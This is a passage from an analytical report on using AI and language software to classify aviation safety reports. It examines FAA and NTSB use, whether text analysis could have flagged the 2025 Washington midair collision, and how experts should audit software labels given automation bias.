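The FAA has also been deploying a tool from Palantir to predict problems with take-offs and landings, according to Politico's *Aviation officials turn to AI for combating runway issues* (2026). The FAA's conference paper does not mention Palantir, so the tool's relation to ASIP is unclear. FOD News, summarising Politico's reporting, lists the Palantir tool's inputs as airport surface radar, NTSB filings, weather data, drone sightings and live aircraft tracking. Werner (2026) writes in *FAA Announces AI Models To Fix Its Safety And Congestion Issues* that the FAA could use the results to decide on new guidance, investment or upgrades at problem locations.

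In April 2026 the FAA banned parallel landings at San Francisco International Airport after the tool flagged a cluster of collision-avoidance alerts. Onboard equipment gives these alerts when another aircraft comes too close, and the cluster was linked to incorrectly applied landing procedures. The case shows that pattern-finding software can lead to a major operational decision, but it provides little evidence about the analysis of written reports, because the decisive data were automatic alerts.

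Newswav's *FAA is turning to AI to reduce the number of close calls* reports that the tool's developers designed it to find recurring patterns, not to predict a single event with several causes. According to the article, the tool therefore could not have prevented the March 2026 collision at LaGuardia Airport in New York, in which an Air Canada Express aircraft hit a fire truck on a runway, killing both pilots.

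There is less evidence about the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body. According to Dubois in *EASA, FAA And IATA Plan Growing AI Use For Incident Analysis*, senior executives said at an IATA conference in Marrakesh that IATA, EASA and the FAA were increasingly using AI to process incident reports and detect safety trends. Their statement is a reason to count IATA as a user, but it doesn't show how accurate the analysis is or whether any airline has changed its practice as a result.

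Announcements can also mix present use with hopes. For instance, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *AI Strategy* for 2026–2027 says language processing "will empower" the department to find risks buried in narrative reports before they lead to catastrophic failures.

### Proposing a risk class

EASA's module C comes closest to a safety judgement. For the captain's report, it might propose "runway collision" as the accident that could have happened, a high potential loss of life, and the first officer's lookout as the barrier that worked. It would also look for a score the airline had already assigned and convert scores from two other rating methods to the European scheme. A person can change the proposal, but a plausible score may affect how closely anyone examines the event.

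The narrative may lack facts that the score depends on. For example, if the controller also saw the danger and told the arriving aircraft to go around, two barriers worked instead of one, but the software could get this information only from the controller's report.

Powel's more general concern is that AI tools may smooth out the data so much that important details disappear. Serious accidents are rare, and they involve either unusual circumstances or ordinary ones that combine in an unusual way. A model trained on thousands of routine events may therefore be least reliable on the most important reports.

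He also asks what happens when several layers of AI interpret the same event. An airline's software might summarise the captain's report and leave out "last leg of a 4 leg day". If the authority receives only the summary, its own software can't recover that detail, however accurate that software is. Two layers of human staff can also lose facts this way, but they may be more likely to call the captain and ask.

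### Accident investigation at the NTSB

The NTSB, which determines the probable cause of civil aviation accidents in the United States, stated in a 2024 plan required by federal rules that it had no AI uses to report. Many of the experiments described so far used its published reports, but outside researchers generally ran them, so they are not evidence that the NTSB uses such tools.

Under its September 2025 AI plan, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) requires senior data and technology officials and a governance body to review any AI system before deployment. They consider, among other things, whether the system could influence an investigation's conclusions or the board's safety recommendations. The plan lists obstacles to using AI, including a shortage of specialists, limited computing resources and the need to protect sensitive investigation data. It names no tool for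 classifying reports.

### Evidence of time saved and earlier detection

Powel says airlines already use tools similar to EASA's to meet their reporting duties, and that safety departments use analytical tools, but he names no airline and gives no results. For EASA, he presents a forecast of how much staff time AI will save, but the improvements the agency had already made came from simpler changes, such as prefilled forms and grouping reports by organisation. Pimm and colleagues say Air France's experts could save time but do not report how long coding took with and without the tool.

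Whether suggestions save time depends on how often they are right. Suppose an analyst needs ten minutes to code a report unaided, four minutes to confirm a correct set of suggestions, and 13 minutes to notice and replace a wrong one. If p is the share of reports with fully correct suggestions, the average time in minutes is:

time = 4p + 13(1 − p) = 13 − 9p

The classifier got every category right for 70% of the Canadian occurrence reports in the previous section, which would give an average of 6.7 minutes per report and save a third of the analyst's time. For ASRS human factors, it got every category right for 20% of reports, which would give an average of 11.2 minutes, so the analyst would be faster without the tool. With these invented times, suggestions save time only if more than a third of them are fully correct. An analyst who accepts suggestions without reading the report would be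 even faster, so a timing study also has to check the quality of the codes.

Preparing the tool also takes time. *A Natural Language Processing Model for Analyzing Aviation Safety Event Reports* (2023) describes a model trained on more than 50,000 rows of voluntary-report data that people had labelled by hand. At one minute per row, the labelling would take over 800 hours. An organisation with years of coded reports has already done this work, and an LLM may need far fewer examples, but someone still has to label reports to test it. A safety office also cannot assume that people work faster with an LLM's help. In the experiment with 410 online workers described earlier, those who saw an LLM's suggestions did not work faster.

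Earlier detection is harder to demonstrate. The similarity search found Air France's loud runway warnings only years after the pilots complained. A search for volcanic ash reports found a peak in spring 2010, when an Icelandic eruption had already made the hazard obvious. San Francisco is a stronger case because the FAA acted on a current pattern. But to show that the software gave an earlier warning, the FAA would need to estimate when its analysts would have noticed the alerts without it.

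An organisation could measure both benefits by running a new tool alongside its existing process for a few months, timing analysts on comparable batches of reports and recording the date on which each method first identified a hazard. The Flight Safety Foundation recommends this kind of trial, and says organisations should use measures such as faster hazard identification and fewer repeat events to demonstrate a tool's value before expanding it. It also warns that decisions have to keep pace with the analysis. If an airport takes six months to repair an unlit sign, finding the pattern in the reports two days sooner will make little difference to crews taxiing past it.

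## Could report analysis have given warning of the 2025 Washington collision?

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard died. Software that analyses safety reports could probably have flagged the danger beforehand. But controllers at the airport had been raising it since 2013, so failure to detect the risk was only part of the problem.

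The jet was about to land on runway 33, and the helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter over the bank at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below an aeroplane approaching that runway. The gap would be smaller if the helicopter flew closer to the middle of the river. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The helicopter crew had told the controller that they could see the jet, and he had approved their request for visual separation, which meant keeping clear of it by eye.

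### Written reports and radar data

After the crash, the NTSB compared reports from the various reporting systems with data from radar and aircraft recorders. The table shows how many close encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport each source contained. The sources cover different periods, and several reports may describe the same event.

| Source | Type of data | Period | Encounters |
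|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | Text | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 of 16,116 reports |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | Text | Jan 2011–Aug 2023 | 26 of 520 reports |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Text | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | 90 of 172,518 reports |
| ASRS | Text | 1988–2024 | 33 reports |
| Army near-miss reports | Text | Oct 2019–Feb 2025 | None |
| Collision-avoidance instructions to airline pilots | Aircraft recorders | 2021–2024 | 78 |
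| Within 500 feet, helicopter on Route 1 or 4 | Radar | Jan 2018–Feb 2025 | 348 |
| Within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | Radar | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 15,214 |

The figure of 15,214 became the best-known warning sign, but it came from radar, so no analysis of text would have produced it. ASIAS, the FAA's data-sharing programme with the industry, supplied the count. ASIAS also holds voluntary reports, which were not the source of this number, although FlightGlobal quoted Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, as saying in March 2025 that the data came from a voluntary reporting system.

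Close calls with helicopters made up only about one in 190 of the airline pilots' reports and one in 1,900 of the controllers' mandatory ones. Even a fairly inaccurate classifier can help find reports this rare. Suppose one had found 90% of the 90 relevant mandatory reports and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the others. It would have flagged 943 reports over 11 years, only 81 of them correctly. That is about seven a month, few enough for one analyst to read. If someone had thought to search the reports for "helicopter", that might have worked nearly as well.

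### What the reports described

The FAA applied software to the reports only after the crash. For the investigation, ASIAS provided a summary of close-call reports based on an AI classifier. The summary listed evasive action after collision-avoidance alerts, complex airspace, late or missing warnings from controllers, and abandoned landings. It also listed runway 33, because several reports described evasive manoeuvres on the approach to it.

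This is the best evidence that text analysis could have given a warning, but the task was easier after the crash because the investigators already knew which airport and which type of event to ask about. In 2024, the software would have had to pick out the helicopter hazard at Washington from all the other hazards across all airports.

NTSB staff also read 13 ASRS reports from 2010 to 2024 individually. They too noticed runway 33, and they found two themes missing from the AI summary: a single controller handling both helicopters and aeroplanes, and helicopters flying above their permitted height. The NTSB later included both in its account of the causes. The comparison shows why an analyst should read some of the original narratives as well as a summary. It doesn't show that people are better at finding themes, because the staff and the software worked on different reports.

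In one of the 13 reports, a pilot landing on runway 33 wrote that a helicopter crew had confirmed seeing the aeroplane and then appeared to turn directly into its path. The pilot's account supplied an explanation that position data lacked, since radar can show how close two aircraft came but not whether one crew had agreed to avoid the other by eye.

The reports also covered encounters that could be missing from the collision-avoidance data. Collision-avoidance equipment on airliners can warn pilots of nearby traffic or instruct them to climb or descend, but it suppresses the instructions below 900 feet during a landing. ASIAS analysts had noticed a cluster of instructions near bridges north and south of the airport, but could not detect any closer to the airport. Washington looked safer than average, with 13.9 instructions per 10,000 flights against 21.7 nationally. Yet one ASRS reporter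 described changing course to avoid a helicopter at about 400 feet on the approach to runway 33.

### Why report counts are not rates

Counting the reports would not have told the FAA how often aircraft came close to each other. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = flights × encounters per flight × share of encounters reported

Suppose two airports each have 100,000 flights a year. The first has 40 close encounters, and pilots report 10% of them. The second has 10, and pilots report 60%. The first airport produces 4 reports and the second 6, so the second appears more dangerous even though it is safer. Labelling every report correctly would not fix this, because the unreported encounters would still be missing.

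The share of incidents that are reported can be close to zero. Military helicopters made 79% of the helicopter flights on the charted routes near the airport in the 13 months before the crash, but the Army's near-miss system contained no reports from the area. If an analyst had ranked helicopter operators by number of reports, the Army would have looked like one of the safest.

Reports were missing for several reasons. A helicopter crew without collision-avoidance equipment gets no alert when their aircraft sets one off in an airliner, and the FAA had no established process for telling the helicopter's operator. Crews who had kept clear by eye may not have thought anything had gone wrong. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, required pilots to report when the equipment instructed them to climb or descend, but not when it only warned of traffic. Since the equipment gives no such instructions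 below 900 feet on approach, pilots did not have to report conflicts there.

Culture also affects reporting. Homendy, in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, cites research in which pilots said they were put off reporting by the effort, fear of the consequences and doubt that it would change anything. A former quality-control specialist at the Washington tower told investigators that many losses of separation went unreported, and that managers often discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad". Other controllers said they felt comfortable reporting.

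NASA cautions that near midair collisions, for example, may seem more concentrated in one area than in another in ASRS data simply because pilots there know the programme better and are more willing to report. NASA cannot fully measure these biases, so it treats the number of reports of a type of event as a minimum for how often it happens.

Report counts also need to be compared with the number of flights. Only about 7% of aircraft landing from the south used runway 33, and nearly all the others used runway 1. If an archive contained ten reports of conflicts on the approach to runway 1 and four on the approach to runway 33, runway 33 would have about five times as many reports per landing.

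The NTSB wants a measure of close encounters that does not depend on anyone filing a report. Its *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* recommends that the FAA define a close encounter objectively and create a public database of where such encounters happen. The count depends heavily on the definition used, since near Washington there were 390 encounters a month within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, 65.6 within 1,000 feet, and 5.6 within 500 feet. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) reports that the NTSB set up a group to examine the data partly because early estimates conflicted.

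### Who already knew

In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. A working group of tower controllers then proposed moving Route 4 east, over a motorway and away from the approach to runway 33. Members told investigators that the group raised the idea again in later years. One recalled hearing that the route had to stay where it was for continuity of government or security reasons. The NTSB could not obtain any record of the proposals or the replies.

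The group tried a smaller change in 2022, asking the FAA to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart to warn pilots. One was where Route 4 met the approach to runway 33. The FAA changed some zone boundaries at the group's request but left out the hotspots, saying that the term applied to movements on the ground and did not fit the chart's specification.

The controllers had chosen the hotspots using reports from Aviation Risk Identification and Assessment (ARIA), an FAA system that scans radar data for risky encounters, so software was already detecting the pattern. From June 2022 to May 2025, ARIA flagged 874 encounters around the airport for review. The FAA's air traffic organisation classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls over the same period. Homendy says the reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken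 a rule, and the rules allowed visual separation.

The analyses that senior FAA staff saw before the crash did not single out Washington, because they combined all of an airport's traffic and did not examine helicopters separately. In March 2025 the agency's acting head, Chris Rocheleau, told Congress that "something was missed" and partly blamed the volume of data, which he put at "tens of millions of pieces".

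In January 2026 the NTSB found that the causes included the route's closeness to a runway approach and the FAA's failure to regularly review routes and available data or act on recommendations to reduce the risk. It also cited heavy reliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the controllers' workload, and the Army's failure to make sure pilots knew how far off their altimeters could be.

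The lack of effective data sharing contributed to the collision. The Army did not take part in ASIAS, and PSA had no access to the FAA's radar data on close encounters. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been setting off alerts in airliners, which suggests that others might have acted on the same information. The NTSB has asked the FAA to notify everyone involved in such an event while the data are still available.

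### Would an earlier warning have made a difference?

The argument for text analysis is that people had read many of the reports without seeing the pattern. Committees of managers, union representatives and safety officials reviewed pilots' and controllers' voluntary reports. PSA, its pilots' union and the air traffic controllers' union all told the NTSB that they had not identified a heightened risk of collision with helicopters at the airport. A similarity search starting from the 2013 near miss might have led them to an ASRS report from July 2015 about another near miss on the approach to runway 33. The two records were in different databases, so the search would have had to cover both.

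A growing file of such cases could also have strengthened the controllers' proposal. Managers may find it harder to dismiss a series of reports by airline pilots who do not know each other than the opinion of a local group. The file would still have been there after the people who remembered 2013 had left.

However, the controllers had data to support their 2022 request, and the FAA still rejected the hotspots because of what the word "hotspot" meant. Reviewers who saw no near collisions among 874 flagged encounters might also have dismissed a list of flagged reports. The FAA left the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport in place for more than 11 years after the first proposal, then closed it about six weeks after the crash. Most of the warning data had existed for years, but the crash made the risk much harder to dismiss.

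Earlier text analysis would therefore probably have produced a warning, but whether the FAA would have moved the route is much less certain. An analysis team with no authority over routes would have needed a manager who was required to answer its warning in writing by a set date.

### The search for other hot spots

The FAA then looked for similar risks elsewhere. In March 2025 Rocheleau told Congress that the agency was examining ten hot spots and using machine learning and language modelling to scan incident reports and other data.

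The first published result concerned Harry Reid International Airport in Las Vegas, where many helicopters carry tourists. According to the FAA's *Rotorcraft Safety Roundtable Media Readout* (2025), helicopter operators had agreed to avoid the arrival and departure corridors, but the agreements did not define those corridors. Controllers also failed to warn returning helicopters and nearby aeroplanes about each other. The FAA had controllers direct the helicopters more actively and issue more warnings, and "proximity events" fell by 30% in three weeks.

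It is unclear what fell by 30%. The Washington Examiner's *FAA finds safety concerns that could lead to collision at Las Vegas* quotes Rocheleau giving the same figure for "traffic alert and collision avoidance system reports". The two measures may cover different events. The FAA also gave no totals, which matter because a fall from 20 events to 14 could easily be chance, while a fall from 200 to 140 almost certainly would not be. Three weeks is also a short time for ruling out changes in the weather or the number of tours.

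If the improvement was real, it came from the new procedures. Text analysis may have helped the FAA choose Las Vegas, but the agency has not said which reports, if any, prompted that choice. Staff could have found the vague agreements by reading them, and the missing warnings by listening to the tower's radio. The FAA's national study of helicopter routes, published the same month, used radar tracks, collision-avoidance alerts and near-collision records. Only the near-collision records include reports from pilots, and the NTSB does not mention language software in its description of the study.

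A much larger change followed on 18 March 2026, when the FAA's *Interim Helicopter Separation Procedures* (2026) ordered controllers to stop using visual separation between helicopters and other aircraft in the controlled airspace around busy airports. Controllers there must now use radar to keep these aircraft a set distance apart. In its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy & Federal Aviation Administration Announce New* (2026), the FAA credited a year-long review of traffic data and incident reports, and said it had used AI tools to evaluate airports.

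Text analysis may have contributed to the FAA's order, but the agency had other reasons to act. It had already ended visual separation between helicopters and aeroplanes within five miles of the Washington airport in March 2025. Seven weeks before the order, the NTSB had named reliance on visual separation as a cause of the crash. The announcement also cited two recent conflicts, in San Antonio and Burbank, in which a helicopter had to turn away from an aeroplane on approach. To show what the language software added, the FAA would have to publish the reports the software found and explain what staff learned from them that they had not already learned from radar, the NTSB or the controllers.

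The FAA's response to the NTSB's recommendations has been mixed. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Homendy said the agency was starting to evaluate its data but had not developed a simple definition of a close call (FedScoop, *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame for last year’s DCA*). By September, the NTSB had judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). One dispute was over cockpit equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are, which the NTSB has urged the FAA to require since 2008. In November, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, called for stronger safety oversight and a full assessment of the airport's capacity (Ryan, 2026, *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*).

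## Where should expert reviewers check the software's work?

Human review only helps if reviewers are looking for the right thing and can recognise a mistake, as the 874 flagged encounters near Washington showed. A safety office also has to choose what its experts check, because checking everything may take as long as doing the work by hand.

### Four ways to divide the work

The table compares four arrangements for 10,000 reports. It assumes that an expert spends six minutes on each report, that the software is confident about 60% of them, and that audits and samples cover 5%.

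| Arrangement | What the expert does | Main protection | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | Confirms or changes every suggested label | Against wrong labels in individual records | 1,000 |
| Queue ordering | Codes every report unaided, in an order set by the software | Against serious reports waiting behind routine ones | 1,000 |
| Automatic acceptance | Reviews the reports the software is unsure about and audits some of the others | Against mistakes on difficult reports | 430 |
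| Sampling | Codes a sample to check the totals in trend charts | Against badly wrong totals | 50 |

Mascia and colleagues propose full review for their invented hazard scenarios. An expert must examine, classify and accept each scenario before it enters any record used for certification. Full review puts every narrative and label in front of an expert, but it doesn't protect against errors if the expert clicks "accept" without reading.

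When software orders the queue, its mistakes only cause delays, provided that someone eventually reads every report. It is tempting to stop early, but then the office is using the software to discard reports as well as to order them. Researchers who screen abstracts for literature reviews already stop early. In *Performance of Two AI Approaches in ASReview Compared With Manual Screening*, the reader could stop after screening more than 10% of 4,690 abstracts and then finding 50 irrelevant ones in a row. Suppose a safety office used a similar rule, and 1% of its unread reports described a serious hazard that the software had failed to move forward. A run of 50 reports would contain none of them about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

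In their French work on ADREP categories, Tanguy and colleagues suggested showing an analyst the labels for categories on which their classifier reached 90%, and accepting labels without human verification where its precision exceeded 95%. Air traffic management and bird strikes both passed the stricter test, with a precision of about 96%. Even so, at the measured rates, the classifier would have added about 2,400 wrong labels in those two categories across the archive of 136,861 reports, and missed about 4,500 correct ones. A precision rule does not catch missed labels. If a report describes both a bird strike and a controller's error, and the software assigns only "bird strike", no one opens the report to add the air traffic management label.

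An office can also apply a threshold to each report, as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics does for written descriptions of workplace injuries. It uses the software's code when the score is high enough and a person's code otherwise. To find the best threshold, staff try different settings and compare the resulting codes with a carefully checked set. They also hold back some cases to keep reassessing the software.

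The Bureau of Labor Statistics first used the software only for review and expanded its role gradually. Its *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* shows that software assigned 26% of occupation codes in 2014 and 90% in 2019, but only 65% in 2020. The share left to people rose from 10% to 35% in a year, which would be a problem for an office that had dismissed its coders.

For household spending diaries, the bureau's software sends its low-confidence answers to a person. This made coding more than 70% faster without misclassifying more items, according to *Autocoding open ended text into item codes in the CE Diary survey*. However, about half of the diary entries match a dictionary directly, and a pilot's account of a confusing clearance is much harder to code than an entry such as "milk".

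If the labels are used only for a trend chart, experts can correct the total by checking a sample of reports. Suppose the software labels 400 of 10,000 reports "fatigue". An expert samples 20 of these and finds 16 correct, which suggests about 320 correct labels in all. The expert also samples 480 of the other 9,600 reports and finds ten that involve fatigue, which suggests about 200 misses. The best estimate is therefore 520 reports. Sampling only the labelled reports would have lowered the estimate to 320. The correction changes only the chart, so an analyst who searches the database for fatigue will still miss most of those 200 reports.

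### What the audit can find

Automatic acceptance takes 430 hours of review, with 400 hours for the 4,000 uncertain reports and 30 hours for auditing 300 of the 6,000 accepted ones. That is 570 hours less than full review.

If 3% of the accepted labels are wrong, 180 errors enter the database and the audit sample includes about nine of them. Correcting those nine leaves 171, so the audit mainly serves to estimate the error rate. The estimate is rough, because nine errors in 300 reports are consistent with a true rate of about 1.6% to 5.6%, or roughly 100 to 340 errors in all.

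The audit can miss a small cluster of errors. If ten of the 180 wrong labels hide runway incursions, there is a 60% chance that the audit includes none of them. The office could audit a larger share of the categories where mistakes would be most serious. It could also look for a pattern in the errors it finds. If four of the nine errors found involve the same new taxi procedure, a search for that procedure may find many of the others.

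These figures assume that the auditor recognises every wrong label, which people often fail to do when they can see the software's answer.

### How often people accept wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested for it in 2,784 online workers. Each worker checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The workers believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them and planted errors.

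Workers caught 82% of the typing errors and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a correct figure. Coding a safety report involves both kinds of check. An analyst can easily see that "bird strike" is wrong for a report with no bird in it, but must know the definitions to choose between "loss of control on the ground" and "runway excursion". At the 31% rate, auditors would find about three of the nine wrong labels in the workload example.

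Half of the workers had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggested one. They rejected fewer wrong suggestions than the other workers did, but also fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy hardly differed. A coding tool can discourage corrections in the same way if accepting a label takes one click and changing it means searching a list of 200 values.

Suggestions can also create a false trend. In the experiment with 410 online workers described earlier, five people labelled each of 200 interview excerpts about COVID-19 vaccination. According to *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, the majority chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed when people worked without suggestions, and 81–87% when they saw them. The number of excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data" rose from four to 19. After introducing suggestions, a safety office could see a similar jump in reports labelled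 "confusion" with no change in how crews were flying.

Online workers have less knowledge and less at stake than safety analysts. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The four that found none all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three of the nine also tested experts on such tasks, and their evidence of bias was much weaker than that of the other six.

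Expertise does not always protect people from being misled by wrong suggestions, though. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The suggestions were wrong much more often than those of real systems, and no patient depended on the ratings. By contrast, in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, made-up AI advice on ear infections misled medical students the most, and doctors with at least 11 years' experience showed no automation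 bias.

A missing alert can mislead people as well. Sánchez also describes a test in which ten breast-screening specialists read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. An analyst might likewise read a report less carefully if the software placed it near the bottom of the queue.

Hospital coding is closer to the work of a safety office, since coders read a narrative and choose from a long list of categories. In *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025), 15 coders each labelled 20 patient notes, half of them with codes suggested by a software tool. The suggestions cut the median time by 46% for notes averaging 307 words, but made no significant difference to it for notes averaging 166 words. Accuracy was higher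 with suggestions, at 67% against 62% for long notes and 70% against 60% for short ones, but these differences could have been due to chance. The tool offered five to seven codes for each note, which may have encouraged coders to compare them. The paper does not separately report what coders did when all the suggestions were wrong.

*Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding* reports that in a longer hospital trial, covering 13 weeks of routine work, coding became much faster while accuracy remained high. Use of the tool rose from 37% to 91%. Coders may have learned when to trust its suggestions or may have stopped questioning them, and the adoption figure doesn't show which.

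None of these experiments tested aviation safety analysts. The results are a good reason to expect some automation bias in analysts' work, but they don't show how much.

### Testing the usual remedies

**Hiding the suggestion.** An expert who has not seen the software's label cannot be influenced by it. Kaplan's *Note to Reviewer* (2021) describes a Bureau of Labor Statistics plan to test this on online workers, who would see suggested job titles either before or after making their own choice. The note reports no results. It mentions a possible drawback: people might abandon a correct answer once they see that the computer's suggestion is different. Hiding every suggestion would remove most of the time saving, because the expert would have to code each report from scratch. For the audit, it requires no extra time, since the 30 hours already allow six minutes per report.

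Kaplan's plan would also have compared showing analysts probabilities, rankings or no extra information. A score of 0.55 might prompt an analyst to look harder, but 0.97 might discourage checking. Software can also give written reasons, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Explanations are probably most useful when the expert can check them quickly. An analyst can find "both of us were fatigued" in the captain's report within seconds, but checking a fluent argument that the crew must have been confused takes almost as much thought as judging the report unaided.

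**Inserting known cases.** An office can plant reports with deliberately wrong labels and count how many its reviewers correct. If they correct 30 of 50 planted errors, they catch about 60% of errors. If they also correct 120 real errors, there were probably about 200 real errors in total, and about 80 remain. This estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. The experiment with 410 workers included easy questions to test whether people understood the task. Seeing suggestions did not significantly change the failure rate on these questions, though it greatly changed the labels people chose elsewhere. The office must also remove the planted reports before anyone uses the data to measure trends.

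If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors independently, together they catch 84%, because both miss only 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. But reviewers who see the same suggestion are not independent. In the experiment with 410 workers, the share of GPT-4's labels that all five people chose rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% when the labels were highlighted. High agreement between reviewers could therefore come from seeing the same suggestion. A second reviewer is more useful if they see neither the suggestion nor the first reviewer's decision.

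There is less evidence for training and bonuses. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received wrong advice in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received only correct advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a chance at a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus made no meaningful difference, but workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. A safety office might therefore assign its audits of the software to the analysts who are most sceptical of it.

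### When corrections train the next version

Each correction can become a training example. In active learning, the software sends the expert only borderline reports to judge, as in the bird-strike simulation by Tanguy and colleagues described earlier.

No expert checked most of the training examples in that simulation. Any report that scored above 0.8 counted as a bird strike in the next round, and a random selection of other reports counted as having no bird strike. By the tenth round, 14% of the reports that the classifier labelled as bird strikes did not have the bird-strike code in the archive. The simulated expert answered with the archive's codes, so fatigue and suggestions could not affect its answers.

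If experts review only borderline reports, they will also miss any mistakes the software makes with high confidence, such as filing laser attacks under "other". Adding some randomly chosen reports to each round would give the experts a chance to find these mistakes.

If analysts accept wrong suggestions, the errors enter the training data as confirmed labels, where they may do more damage than analysts' own mistakes. In the French archive, analysts had filed about one in five reports of fuel spilled during refuelling under "other" instead of "ground handling". The classifier still learned the right category because the other four fifths were correct. But if the software files a new kind of event under "other" and analysts accept nearly every suggestion, the next version will have almost no correct examples to learn from and will make the same mistake with more confidence.

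The tool's measured accuracy could rise at the same time. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from people who worked unaided, but 0.79 against labels from people who saw its suggestions.

An office can limit this by recording whether an analyst chose each label unaided, accepted the software's label, changed it, or never saw it. It can then test the software only on labels that analysts chose unaided, and give such labels more weight in training. Without this record, nobody can tell later which labels analysts chose unaided.

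### What analysts learn by reading

An analyst who reads hundreds of ordinary reports learns what normal operations look like, including which airports have confusing signs and how crews describe a new procedure. This helps the analyst notice unusual reports. With automatic acceptance, the analyst mostly reads the 4,000 reports that were difficult for the software, and may become less familiar with routine operations.

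The best evidence of a similar loss comes from medicine. Sánchez reviews a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so a change in patients could explain some of the fall. Finding a growth on a screen is also a different skill from recognising a hazard in a narrative, and the research described here has no comparable figures for safety analysts.

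Aviation analysts may be partly protected because they learned much of their expertise in other jobs. NASA says each ASRS analyst has at least ten years' experience in a field such as flying, air traffic control or maintenance. But that experience goes out of date. A captain who retired in 2015 has never flown many of today's procedures and may learn about them mainly from the reports.

Software can also lead analysts to reports they would not otherwise have read. An airline's safety officers used timePlot, the similarity search described earlier, to examine airports where their aircraft might have to divert. They found an unusual number of runway overruns, caused by poor drainage, at an airport in central Russia that few of the airline's pilots would have known from normal flying. The airline changed its procedure for emergency landings there.

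As a precaution, each analyst could read and code 20 randomly chosen reports a week without seeing the software's suggestions. At six minutes each, this takes only two hours, and the codes can also serve as the audit.

### Is full review worth the time?

The main argument for full review is that a report can need attention even when its label is correct. Suppose a crew hits a bird and mentions in the last line that the emergency checklist left out a step. The software labels the report "bird strike" with a score of 0.99, and nobody learns about the missing step. At ASRS's rate of one alert per 280 reports, the 6,000 accepted reports in the workload example would include about 21 that deserved an alert, and the audit would contain only one of them. The true number might be lower, since reports that are easy to label may be more routine.

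The argument against full review is that people make many errors too. Kaplan puts trained coders' accuracy on workplace injuries at 54–82%, and says software has matched and sometimes exceeded it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Deep neural networks* reports a similar result, but notes that the software still made many errors. *Screenathon 2.0* attributes inconsistent screening of research papers partly to fatigue and uneven expertise. Tanguy and colleagues found that missing or wrong human codes were as common as classifier errors in three easily confused landing categories in the French archive. If analysts mislabelled 5% of the 6,000 easy reports, full review would leave 300 errors, compared with 180 under automatic acceptance.

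*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the text coding from 14 political science papers with 13 large language models (LLMs), three doctoral students and 165 online workers. Recent LLMs agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and disagreements occurred mostly in the same ambiguous texts. Clearer coding rules reduced disagreement among both people and the more capable models. These findings suggest that a safety office could run several models, send experts the reports on which the models disagree, and use those reports to improve its definitions.

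These comparisons support letting software assign common labels, but they don't test whether it would notice the missing checklist step, for which there may be no category. An office can separate labelling reports from looking for hazards, as ASRS does by screening every report but fully coding only a selection. According to NASA's *about Our Staff*, the ASRS analysts' first task is to identify hazards that need immediate action.

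In the workload example, an expert could spend one minute reading each of the 6,000 accepted reports for anything unusual, without seeing its label. That would add 100 hours, bringing the total to 530, a little over half the time full review takes.

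## How can an organisation show that a tool is good enough for its use?

A classifier that misses one report in ten may be good enough to suggest codes to an analyst, but not to decide which reports can wait. An organisation therefore has to work out the consequences of its tool's mistakes before it can say how accurate the tool needs to be.

### What a mistake leads to

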